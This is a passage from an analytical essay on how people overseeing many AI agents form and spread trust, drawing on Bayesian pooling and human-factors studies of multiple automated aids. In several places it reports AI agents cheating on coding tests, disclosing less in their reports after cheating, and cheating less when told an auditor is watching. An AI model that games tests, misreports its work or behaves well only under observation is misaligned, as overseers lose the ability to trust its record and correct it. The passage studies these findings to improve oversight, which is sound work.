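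Without such a test, the third premise is a reasonable guess. It is most likely to hold for agents the overseer knows nothing about, since people readily relied on group membership in those cases, and least likely to hold for agents with a clear record on the screen.

The overseer may also choose an unhelpful group. People seem to use groups they can see, but an agent's combination of model and instructions is often hidden. Suppose a support agent deletes a customer's records because of a tendency in the model it runs on. An overseer who thinks of it as a support agent will restrict the other support agents, some of which run on different models, but will let a coding agent that runs on the first agent's model keep its permission to delete files.

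## When judging by the group is accurate

When an agent has a short record, the average for similar agents often predicts how it will do on its next task better than its own record does. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that an overseer who judges agents by their group will misplace trust. An overseer who restricts every support agent after one misbehaves may have picked an unhelpful group, but that isn't a reason to stop using groups.

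In 1972, the economist Edmund Phelps described an employer who cannot see how good an applicant is, but knows the applicant's test score, which is partly luck, and the average for the applicant's group. The employer's best estimate lies between the score and the group average, and it is closer to the average when the test is less reliable. Two applicants with the same score therefore get different estimates if their groups have different averages, even if the employer has no ill will towards either group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It is often unjust and illegal when the applicants are human, but the employer's calculation is correct if the group averages are accurate.

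### Combining a record with an average

Suppose a new agent fails 3 of its first 20 tasks (15%), while similar agents fail 2% of theirs on average. Partial pooling estimates the new agent's true failure rate as a weighted average of the two rates.

The weights depend on how much the true rates vary from agent to agent. Statisticians often describe such variation with a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has a mean, m, and a strength, k, and a larger k means that the agents are bunched more tightly around the mean. The share of agents whose true failure rate is p is proportional to

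p^(km − 1) × (1 − p)^(k(1 − m) − 1)

An agent with failure rate p will fail x tasks out of n with a probability proportional to

p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Multiplying the two expressions shows how plausible each value of p is after the overseer has seen the record. The exponents add up:

p^(km + x − 1) × (1 − p)^(k(1 − m) + n − x − 1)

This is another beta curve, with km + x where km used to be and a strength of k + n instead of k. The old mean was km ÷ k, so the new one is

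estimate = (km + x) ÷ (k + n)

In effect, the overseer adds k imaginary tasks, failed at the average rate, to each agent's real record. If k is 50, that adds one failure in 50 tasks to the agent's real 3 in 20, making 4 in 70, or 5.7%. If k is 500, it adds ten failures in 500 tasks, making 13 in 520, or 2.5%.

| Agent's record | Raw rate | Estimate if k = 50 | Estimate if k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
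| 0 failures in 20 tasks | 0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 failures in 20 tasks | 15% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 30 failures in 200 tasks | 15% | 12.4% | 5.7% |

The right k depends on how much the agents' true failure rates vary, so an overseer who picks it by temperament will probably get it wrong. When k is 50, about one agent in twelve has a true failure rate above 5%, so three early failures may well indicate an unreliable agent. Hardly any agents have a rate that high when k is 500, and the same three failures are mostly bad luck. Agents that share one model and one set of instructions should have a large k.

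Some monitoring software already pools in this way. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes RiskGate, a system that mixes the record for each segment of agent activity with the overall record. The constants that set the weight of the overall record are 500 for one channel of data and 300 for another. After 20 observations, a segment's own record would count for about 4% of the estimate in the first channel and 6% in the second. The paper relates these constants to the length of the system's observation windows. Unless the segments also happen to be similar enough to justify this weighting, the system will be slow to notice an unusual one.

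### Eighteen batters

The best-known test of pooling comes from baseball. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. (A batting average is the share of official attempts that produce a hit.) Efron and Morris moved each player's figure most of the way towards the average of all 18, giving his own record a weight of only 21%, which corresponds to a k of roughly 170. They calculated the weight from the spread of the 18 averages, and luck alone could explain most of that spread.

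On the study's scale, the total squared error fell from 17.56 with the players' own averages to 5.01 with the pooled ones. The pooled prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was an exceptionally good hitter. He started the season batting .400. The pooled prediction for the rest of the season was .290, and he batted .346. The method reduces the expected error for the players as a whole, but it can increase it greatly for a player far from the average. With 18 players, the expected squared error for such a player can be up to 4.6 times what it would be if the forecaster used only that player's record.

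A partial remedy is to cap how far the method can move a player's prediction from his own record. One version of the cap raised the prediction for Clemente to .334 and reduced the total error further, to about 4.5. But it made the largest error in the sample worse. Munson had started at .178 and went on to bat .316, and the cap lowered his prediction from .244 to .233. Forty-five attempts were too few to show that Clemente's start reflected talent and Munson's bad luck. Clemente's performance in earlier years did show his talent, but an overseer has no such record for a new agent.

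Reducing total error is also a questionable goal for an overseer looking for bad behaviour. Slightly better estimates of fifteen ordinary agents help little if the sixteenth deletes a database.

### One bad agent in a hundred

A beta curve like the one above has a single hump or slope, so it describes agents that range gradually from better to worse. Some populations instead contain distinct kinds of agent. Suppose 1 agent in 100 fails 30% of its tasks, while the rest fail 1%. The average failure rate is about 1.3%, even lower than before. What should an overseer conclude about an agent that fails three of 20 tasks?

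The chance that a bad agent produces this record is proportional to 0.3³ × 0.7¹⁷, and the chance that an ordinary agent does is proportional to 0.01³ × 0.99¹⁷. The first is about 75 times the second. Ordinary agents outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so the odds that this agent is bad are 75 to 99, a chance of about 43%. An overseer who assumed that the agents were all much alike, with a k of 500, would have estimated its failure rate at 1.8% and not investigated further.

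That comparison slightly understates how well a beta curve can do, because a k of 500 is far too high for this population. A beta curve that matches the population's average and spread has a k of about 14. It does better, but still has the wrong shape.

| Failures in 20 tasks | Chance that the agent is bad | Estimated failure rate, two kinds of agent | Estimated failure rate, beta curve with k = 14 |
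|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 43% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 97% | 29% | 12.3% |

With two kinds of agent, an overseer should do nothing after two failures and take the agent out of service after four. The beta curve's estimates rise steadily, with no point at which the overseer has a reason to do anything in particular. Even the 13.5% in the third row is slightly misleading, since no agent fails at that rate. This agent fails either 1% or 30% of the time, and ten more tasks would usually show which.

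An overseer may not be able to learn how the population is distributed from the agents on hand. If 1 agent in 100 is bad, there is a 60% chance that a group of fifty contains none. An overseer who fitted a curve to such a group would find its members similar, choose a large k, and then apply that k to any bad agent that arrived later.

Agents' behavior can cluster strongly by model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 1,260 agents coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, for example by writing in the answer that the faulty test expected. The agents worked in teams with a scripted teammate, and when that teammate said nothing, 62.9% of them cheated. But this average does not describe any of the seven models. Two Claude models never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol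 and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did, and the other three cheated between 78% and 83% of the time.

These results support the objection to the fourth premise as much as they limit it. The belief that AI agents cheat about 63% of the time would be useless to an overseer, but one who believed that a particular model cheats on impossible tests would hardly need the individual agent's record. The group also has to be defined by the agents' circumstances as well as their model. In the same team's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated 78% of the time beside a silent teammate, 98% after the teammate admitted to cheating, and 45% after the teammate reported the faulty test honestly.

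Even a good grouping needs enough data. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured the cheating rates of 44 model versions over 60 attempts each. Sixty attempts are plenty to distinguish a version that never cheats from one that usually does, but a version that cheats 2% of the time still has about a 30% chance of not cheating in any of them.

An overseer can also pool one agent's records from different kinds of work, using its record on payments to help predict how it will handle invoices. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, found that this worked better than a single overall score per agent only when the agents differed greatly, there was little evidence about each agent's individual skills, and performance was correlated across skills.

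### Seeing the average and losing the members

People are good at judging averages by eye. *Seeing Sets* (Ariely, 2001) reports experiments in which people looked at sets of spots of different sizes. Afterwards they could judge the average size quite accurately, but they knew little about the individual spots apart from the range of sizes. An overseer who knew a group of agents in this way would know that some agent was much worse than the others, but not which one.

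Vision also seems to do some partial pooling. Neumann, Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Seeing the Mood of a Crowd*, found that when people judged how angry or happy one face in a group looked, the group's average expression biased their answers. The researchers suggest that this could be useful because a viewer who has seen one face poorly can improve the guess by using the more accurate average, which is also the reasoning behind the formula.

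Judging by the group goes wrong when the group is mixed, as the formula does. In *Ensemble Coding of Crowd with Cross-Category Facial Expressions*, participants saw crowds that combined two categories of expression. They found the average of the two as familiar as the faces they had seen, although it had not been in the crowd. A manager who pictures a typical agent that cheats 63% of the time makes a similar mistake.

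People also tend to leave exceptions out of the average. In *The Outlier Paradox*, Epstein, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues showed 26 students twelve lines for a fifth of a second and asked for the lines' average tilt. In half the trials, two of the lines leaned 72 degrees away from the rest. The students' answers were closer to the average of the other ten than to the average of all twelve, although the odd lines still had some influence. In a later experiment, that influence shrank the longer people looked. Haberman and Whitney had earlier found the same thing with groups of twelve faces, where people discounted the two odd faces even though those faces did not stand out to them.

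Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge error rates the way they judge tilted lines. If they do, the manager of the four hundred bookkeepers would leave out the forty guessers, who make about four-fifths of the errors, and estimate her staff's error rate at about 1% when it is really 5%.

With emotional faces, the error often goes the other way. *Stay calm in crowds* (Luo, Bartlett and Nicholls, 2025) reports that earlier studies found that strongly emotional faces attract attention and make a crowd's average emotion seem more extreme than it is, though not in every kind of task. *Depressive Tendency Biases Ensemble Perception of Emotional Faces* found the same exaggeration for negative emotions. So we can't safely predict whether one bad agent will drop out of an overseer's impression of the group or dominate it. That may depend on whether the failure was dramatic.

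These experiments differ greatly from oversight. An overseer reads logs for minutes or hours, and the extra time helps. *Processing of Individual Items during Ensemble Coding of Facial Expressions* found that people who saw faces for a twentieth of a second judged the average expression better than individual ones, but judged both better when they looked longer. A later study, *Individual Faces Were Not Discarded During Extracting Mean Emotion Representations*, suggests that people keep information about individual faces when they judge the average. The experiments are best taken as evidence that judging a group accurately does not prove that someone knows its members.

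### Three faults that go by one name

People use the word "stereotyping" for at least three different faults, which correspond to different parts of the calculation.

The overseer may have the wrong group average. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, use the pooling formula to track how reliable an agent's reusable procedures are, and by default they start from an average of 50% with a k of 2. For an agent that really fails 2% of the time, this starting point does harm. Three failures in 20 tasks would give an estimate of 4 in 22, or 18%, which is further from the truth than the raw 15%. They show that pooling with these settings reduces the expected squared error when

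p × (1 − p) ≥ n ÷ (8n + 4)

For 20 tasks, that means true rates between about 14% and 86%. Their experiments were similarly mixed. On 40 financial tasks with their own software, pooling led to 28 correct answers with each of two models, while raw rates led to 15 and 18. The gap was partly because many of the raw-rate runs stopped before producing a valid answer. With other software, the two methods tied on one model, and pooling led to 26 correct answers versus 23 on the other.

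An overseer can also have an accurate average for the wrong group, such as a failure rate for support agents that run on several different models.

The overseer may also give too little weight to the individual's record by treating the members of a varied group as nearly identical. With the earlier figures, the overseer would estimate 2.5% instead of the correct 5.7%. An overseer can just as easily give the record far too much weight, for example by writing off an agent after three failures when k is 500.

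The clearest evidence from psychology is about wrong groupings. In Nafcha and Hertz's star-collecting game, colour had nothing to do with how players behaved, so people who expected more aggression from the other colour were using the wrong grouping and had the wrong average for it. They may also have given individual records too little weight, but people who simply enjoyed beating the other team would have acted the same way.

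The experiments in which people judged AIs after reading about a failure are harder to interpret. Nobody knows how often Kentucky's benefits algorithm errs or how much it resembles the one in Arkansas, so there is no correct answer to compare with the participants' ratings.

It is still unclear whether people generally neglect individual records. In the early experiments that Kunda and Thagard reviewed, individual information influenced judgements more than group information did, but this does not show that people gave it the right weight. With a k of 500, a record of 20 tasks should get only about 4% of the weight. A participant who gave it half would seem open-minded but make a worse prediction. To detect this error, researchers would have to know how much the group's members vary and calculate the right estimate before asking participants for theirs.

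The fourth premise is therefore probably false when the agents in a group share a model version and instructions and do the same kind of work, because the group's record will usually predict an agent's behaviour better than that agent's own short record. The premise is more likely to be true when the overseer groups agents by job title or vendor, or when a few members of the group are of a different kind from the rest.

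### What the record leaves out

All of this assumes that the overseer has counted the failures correctly, and unnoticed defects will make the count too low. The overseer can't rely on the agents' own reports instead, because agents may disclose less when they have cheated. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* estimates that agents mentioned the problem with the test in 83% of reports on honest attempts, but in only 51% of reports on attempts where they cheated.

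Uneven checking also distorts the comparison between groups. If an overseer distrusts one vendor and checks its agents' work twice as often as another vendor's, those agents will have about twice as many known failures even if they are no worse. Dividing failures by the number of tasks checked, instead of the number completed, removes this bias as long as the overseer chooses which tasks to check in the same way for both vendors.

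No such correction works for an agent that behaves well only when observed. Suppose the overseer watches 1,000 of its tasks and sees no failures. With an average of 2% and a k of 50, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 1,050, or about 0.1%, and it will keep falling as the overseer watches more tasks. That estimate is accurate only for observed tasks. Pooling makes the problem worse because the clean record also lowers the estimated failure rates of other agents on the same model, which may behave the same way.

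The experiment with the faulty tests shows a faint sign of this. Ozer and colleagues told half of the teams that a human auditor would review their chat. Cheating was three to eight percentage points lower in those teams, depending on what the scripted teammate had said, even though the notice concerned the chat and not the code. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and the differences are small. But an agent that responded more strongly to such a notice would build a better record than it deserved, and an overseer could discover this only from tasks the agent had no reason to think anyone would check.

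## Trust that spreads from one agent to the others

The evidence so far on the fourth premise, that judging agents by their group misplaces trust, has come from calculations and from questionnaires that people filled in after reading a story. Human factors researchers have come closer to real oversight by giving people several automated aids, making one of them unreliable, and measuring how people treated the rest.

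Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use a modern car to illustrate how one aid's failure can affect trust in the others. If the cruise control fails, the driver may lose trust in it alone. This is component-specific trust, which follows each aid's own performance. The driver may also lose trust in the collision warnings and the lane-keeping, even though they have worked perfectly. This is system-wide trust, which rises or falls for all the aids together. Lopez and colleagues count any spread as system-wide, so the term covers a driver who becomes slightly wary of lane-keeping as well as one who switches everything off.

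An experiment can test whether trust spreads by comparing people who work with several perfect aids and people who work with the same aids except that one makes errors. Researchers then compare how the two groups treat the aids that worked perfectly for both. If the group with the faulty aid treats them differently, trust has spread. Some studies ask people to rate their trust. Others record behaviour, such as how often people follow an aid's advice or check it themselves, which is better evidence of how an overseer would act.

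### From a pasteurisation plant to eight gauges

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which could work automatically or manually. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two never did. Lopez and colleagues report that people's trust in the reliable subsystems didn't depend on how the faulty one performed.

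Later experiments with aircraft gauges found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants follow a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for failures. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability and apply it to each.

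Winter, Rice and Reid point out in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* that with only two aids, the faulty one makes up half the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges and removed the flying task, so that participants had nothing else to do. Trust still spread, even when participants had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four aids that were each either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

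In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) moved to eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that were perfect. They also varied the kind of error. For some participants the faulty aid raised false alarms, and for others it missed real failures. Both kinds of error damaged trust in the seven perfect aids, but false alarms did more damage. They made participants less willing to act when a good aid raised an alarm and less willing to relax when it stayed silent.

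False alarms may spread more distrust than missed failures because they are easier to notice. Somebody who responds to a false alarm checks the gauge and finds nothing wrong, whereas a missed failure may go unnoticed. If overseers of AI agents react the same way, an agent that keeps raising needless alarms will reduce trust in the other agents more than one that quietly skips tests, although skipping tests is more dangerous.

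It is not clear why the pasteurisation plant experiments gave a different result. Lopez and colleagues mention two possibilities. One is that people start by trusting or distrusting a system as a whole and learn to separate its parts later. Lee and Moray's experiments ran over several days, while participants in most of the others had less than an hour with the aids. The other possibility is that pressure leaves people little freedom to judge each aid separately. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust had time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. The four-gauge result without a flying task counts against the simplest version of the pressure explanation, but not against the experience explanation.

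Even an experienced overseer of AI agents may be in the same position as those novices whenever a vendor replaces the model.

### Four aircraft and the cost of checking

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) describes the experiment most similar to overseeing AI agents. Participants supervised four simulated drones, each with software that identified targets as friendly or enemy. Participants could accept an identification or check the image themselves.

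When one of the four drones was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three were always right. They verified identifications more often and spent longer doing so, but still made more mistakes overall. According to Lopez and colleagues, the performance information kept participants from trusting all four drones equally, but it didn't fully prevent the loss of trust in the accurate ones.

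Lopez and colleagues describe similar problems in other studies, including slower responses. In one flight simulation, people who trusted or distrusted the system as a whole did worse with every subsystem, reliable or not.

When distrust of one agent spreads to the others, the overseer most obviously loses time. Suppose someone with twenty agents catches one in an error and starts giving each of the other nineteen an extra six-minute check every day, which takes 114 minutes in total. If the nineteen are sound, the overseer spends almost a quarter of an eight-hour day on checks that were not needed, and none of that time goes to the agent that made the error.

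### Oxygen masks

Winter and colleagues asked 98 people in European countries to imagine being passengers on a four-hour flight. In one version, an alarm sounded and the oxygen masks dropped, then the pilot explained that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. In the other version, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens on the seats on a scale from −3 to +3.

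After the failure, average trust in the five devices fell by about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). This figure is calculated from the published test statistics. In most cases, trust in the other devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks.

That last finding did not hold up well. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) gave the same story to 94 Americans, and gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Both times, participants lost trust in the other devices, but they lost far more in the device that had failed.

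In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice asked 392 participants from India and the United States to rate the five devices and also five people: the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Average trust in everything and everyone except the masks was still about 0.9 standard deviations lower after the failure. About four out of five participants in the uneventful version therefore trusted the rest of the flight more than the average participant in the failure version did.

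These are the clearest figures for how far trust can fall in devices that have not failed. They come from people who had no experience with the devices and no decisions to make, so they probably overstate how much trust an overseer with a log to consult would lose. For operators who had used the aids, Lopez and colleagues report only that trust fell less in the reliable aids than in the faulty one.

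### A good fleet and a bad agent

Nearly all of this research concerns trust in the good aids. But someone who trusts every aid equally will trust the good ones too little and the bad one too much. The second error is easy to overlook because it causes no extra work. The overseer approves the bad agent's output along with the rest.

If a person trusts every aid according to the group's average reliability, the balance between the two errors depends on the number of aids. This would happen, for example, if one aid were 70% reliable and the rest were perfect.

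| Number of aids | Average reliability | Trust in each good aid is too low by | Trust in the faulty aid is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.3% | 3.8 points | 26.3 points |
| 50 | 99.4% | 0.6 points | 29.4 points |

If people average their trust across two gauges, one of them faulty, they undertrust the good one as much as they overtrust the faulty one. With one faulty agent among fifty, averaging barely lowers trust in the good ones, but the faulty one is trusted almost as much as if it had never failed. Pure averaging would therefore be dangerous in a large fleet mainly because it hides the bad agent.

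Real people probably don't average so neatly. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Annabelle Roberts in which one bad experience lowered people's expectations of the next provider. A traveller who finds a holiday rental dirty is more likely to distrust the next rental's owner, who had nothing to do with it. If bad experiences count for more than good ones, the good agents in a large fleet will lose more trust than the table suggests, and their record will protect the faulty one less.

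To test whether good aids protect a faulty one from scrutiny, researchers would have to place the same faulty aid among good aids for some participants and among equally faulty aids for others, then see whether the first group caught fewer of its errors. The experiments with four and eight aids mostly tested how a faulty aid affects trust in perfect ones. Keller and Rice's conclusion implies that people trust the worse of two aids too much, but their study used only two gauges, and the result may not hold for a large group of agents.

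Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, also gave participants two agents to help in a simulated search of an office building. Participants could tell a good agent from a poor one and adjusted their trust accordingly, but each agent's reliability biased how they saw the other. The size and even the direction of the bias depended on whether participants believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots, so a poor agent does not always make a good one look worse.

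Lopez and colleagues saw the bias run the other way in their own experiment. Students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, and the automation in the living room began to fail 40% of the time. Among the 41 students whose house had a single voice assistant, trust in the living-room lights fell from 47 to 21 out of 100. Trust in the other three rooms rose, from an average of 46 to 65, and these students went from automating those rooms in about a third of trials to about half. (Trust in the good rooms barely moved when each room had its own voice.)

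Lopez and colleagues read this as system-wide trust, because ratings changed for rooms whose performance had not. But they concede that the students may have been correcting their trust, which had been oddly low for lights that always worked. Either way, perfect performance in the other three rooms did not protect trust in the living room. The assistant announced every failure aloud, though, which an agent that skips a test does not do.

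That difference suggests how one overseer could make both errors in turn. Until somebody catches a failure, the overseer may credit every agent with the fleet's good record, including one that regularly skips tests. After that, the overseer may start re-checking all the other agents. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether distrust spreads after a failure, but have hardly tested the earlier spread of trust.

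### Where a system ends in the user's mind

If distrust spreads through a system, how far it spreads depends largely on what people consider part of that system. Lopez and colleagues argue that people learn this from the interface. Cruise control may contain many algorithms, but drivers think of it as one thing because it has one button. By the same reasoning, an overseer will tend to treat the agents on one dashboard as one system, or twenty subagents as a single agent if only the director's name appears on the screen.

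Distrust can spread even among agents that look different. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which it spread among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, perhaps because participants still thought of each one as just another drone.

A loss of trust can spread even between different kinds of things. When the oxygen masks failed, people also trusted the airline's chief executive less. The effect also runs from people to machines. In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) told some of their 400 participants that the plane had started to descend unexpectedly and that the pilot had admitted making a mistake. These participants trusted the automated devices less than participants who had read about an uneventful flight did.

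The parts of a system also don't have to depend on one another to work. The masks, flaps and video screens have separate jobs, and a fault in one need not affect the others, but they share a flight and an airline. Things may therefore count as one system just because they belong to the same organisation or serve the same purpose.

The passenger studies can't establish that the loss of trust stays within one system, because every item on the questionnaire concerned the same flight. A better test would also ask about the autopilot on a rival airline's plane. If trust in that autopilot fell too, the cause would be something broader than the system, such as a bad mood.

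There is some evidence that mood helps distrust spread. Rice and colleagues found that age, income, education and knowledge of automation did not predict who would lose trust in the devices that had not failed. The only useful predictor was how negatively a person generally felt when automated devices failed, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the aircraft study and 18% in the car study. Mehta and Rice estimated that about half of the fall in Indian participants' trust in the devices went together with their feelings about the scenario. Feelings and trust were measured in the same questionnaire, so we can't tell which came first. But if unease causes much of the distrust, a clearer diagram of which agents are independent won't stop it from spreading.

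People carry opinions of AI from one kind of work to another as well as from one machine to another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people delegate two unrelated prediction tasks to an AI system. When the system made a systematic error in one task, people trusted it less and delegated less to it in the other, where its predictions were as good as possible. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, found a similar effect with a writing assistant based on a language model. People who first used it in Spanish, its weaker language, later relied on it less in English than people who had started in English. There was also moderate evidence that a good start in English led people to use it more in Spanish. This is the closest result in this research to a good record making up for a weaker one,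 though it involves two languages rather than two agents.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) reports that distrust of one algorithm spread to unrelated algorithms. The group across which people generalize their distrust of an AI may therefore be as broad as algorithms in general.

### When distrust ought to spread

When one AI agent fails, that is often strong evidence about the others, because fifty agents that share a model and instructions also share any fault in them. Losing trust in all of them after one failure is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

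A simple calculation shows how far distrust should spread. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared set of instructions contains a fault. With the fault, every agent fails 30% of its tasks, and without it, every agent fails 1%. Before anyone has checked anything, the expected failure rate is about 1.3%. Then one agent fails a task. A failure is 30 times as likely if the fault exists, so the odds of a fault rise from 1 to 99 to 30 to 99, a probability of 23%. The expected failure rate of all the other agents is now

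23% × 30% + 77% × 1% = 7.7%

or about six times what it was. If each agent instead had its own separate 1% chance of a fault, the failure would raise the estimate for the first agent by the same amount and leave the others at 1.3%. The overseer sees exactly the same event in both cases. Only knowledge of how the agents are built tells them whether to check one agent or fifty.

Justified distrust should also fade quickly. Every correct task by another agent makes the shared fault less likely, and after ten correct tasks in a row its probability is back below 1%. So the right response to a failure with a possible common cause is to check the whole group closely for a short time. This assumes that the overseer checks those ten tasks properly, since hidden failures would look like successes.

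The airline passengers knew nothing about the flaps except that they belonged to an airline whose masks had dropped for no reason. Poor maintenance could easily affect both, so the passengers had reason to trust the flaps less. Winter and colleagues call this spread of distrust "to some extent, illogical", which seems harsh. Lopez and colleagues also note that some plants are safe only when every subsystem works, so an operator should stop using all the subsystems once one becomes unreliable.

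The reply is much weaker for the gauges and the drones. Walliser and colleagues' participants could reasonably suspect at first that the other drones had the same faulty software, but those drones went on to identify every target correctly, and participants had performance information showing this. In the gauge experiments, people who had accurate figures for each aid still let one aid's errors affect how they treated the others. These participants had individual records and gave them too little weight, as the fourth premise predicts. Their behaviour is the best behavioural evidence for that premise, at least for novices working with aids that really were independent.

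With AI agents, it is more useful to ask whether people's distrust matches the cause of a failure. At PocketOS, any agent that could read the file containing the access token could have deleted the database, whatever model it ran on. An overseer who distrusted every agent from the same vendor would have missed some of these agents and suspected others that had no access.

### Has anyone tried this with language-model agents?

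No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people several language-model agents, made one of them unreliable, and measured whether people's reliance on the others changed. Most recent work on trust involves one agent at a time. For example, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people using an agent as a daily assistant, and *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students delegating to a general-purpose agent. *Trust Between AI Agents* studied a team with one failing member, but it examined trust by AI models rather than by people. It found that some models became suspicious of teammates that had never failed.

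*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports the closest experiment with people. Each of its 240 participants made 30 decisions about whether to accept the output of one simulated AI, which corrected grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures. For every ten percentage points more accurate that participants believed the AI to be at the end of one task, they expected it to be three or four points more accurate at the start of the next. A sensible user would not have carried expectations over, because the AI's accuracy was fixed for each task and differed between tasks.

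Participants also learned slowly within each task, changing their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. Someone whose experience justified lowering an estimate from 90% to 70%, for example, would have lowered it to about 80%. People may carry opinions over more readily within a single AI than between two, so the three or four points can't simply be applied to a fleet. The slow learning is more likely to apply. An overseer who learned at half speed would be late to notice that one agent had become unreliable, and then slow to regain trust in the others.

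## Helping people tell agents apart

An overseer may treat fifty agents as one system partly because the software presents them that way. A designer could give each agent its own colour, voice or name, or show each agent's results separately. If these aids let one person judge each of dozens of agents by its own record, the argument's conclusion would be weaker, because oversight could then rely on knowing the individual agents.

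### Showing each agent's results

Walliser and colleagues found that distrust of one faulty drone spread to the other three even when people were given information about how well each was performing. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Some of the 161 students supervised four perfect drones, while others had one drone that identified only 70% of its targets correctly. Some students were told each drone's accuracy before they began and received feedback after every answer. The rest had to work out the drones' accuracy themselves. For each target, a student could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the drone's answer without looking.

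Students without this information trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often, although one was wrong three times in ten. Students with the information rated the faulty drone less trustworthy than the others. But they identified targets only slightly more accurately than the uninformed students, and the faulty drone still lowered their performance with the other three.

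This is odd, because informed students could easily have done well by accepting every answer from the three perfect drones and checking every answer from the fourth. Checking the perfect drones could only introduce mistakes. Apparently the students believed the figures enough to rate the drones differently, but not enough to act on the difference. An overseer might likewise see an agent's excellent record on a dashboard and still re-read all its work because another agent has failed.

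Shaw calls for more research on how to help people trust each agent separately. The same team examined possible remedies in *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2023).

### Colours, wings and names

In 2018, Kluck and colleagues compared four drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes with four similar ones. Lopez and colleagues report that distrust spread in both cases, as measured by what participants said about the drones and how often they followed the drones' advice.

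The different looks may have failed because they didn't mean anything. All four drones did the same job, and participants had no reason to think that a drone's colour was related to its software, so it was sensible to ignore the colour.

Different naming schemes did not affect how much fighter pilots trusted drones in an experiment by Lyons and colleagues, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced pilots flew six missions in a cockpit simulator, each with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made errors. The pilots had to report any odd behaviour and choose a drone to strike a ground target. The researchers also suggested that some drones had different capabilities, but this did not affect the pilots' trust either.

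However, the pilots' distrust of the faulty drone did not noticeably spread to the others, so there was no spread for the names to prevent. Lyons also thought the missions may have given pilots too little reason to care what kind of drone they were using.

The more important result is that the pilots could tell the drones apart without help. This fits the suggestion that people learn with experience to separate the parts of a system. With only thirteen pilots, though, the study could easily have missed a modest spread of distrust from the faulty drone to the others, and Lyons wants it repeated. Four drones are also few enough for one person to watch. Even so, the pilots found the faulty drone more demanding than the reliable ones.

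### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues report the most encouraging result for designers. In their simulated house, 82 students could set the lights by hand or ask a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and one of four female voices.

The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after 12 rounds without errors, and again after 48 rounds in which the living room's automation was unreliable.

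| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Rounds in which students automated the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Rounds in which students automated each other room (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell reliably only for the living room, while with one voice it changed for every room. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices help people trust each component according to its own performance. They did not find that the number of voices affected how much students used the automation. The difference between the two groups' averages in the last row could be chance.

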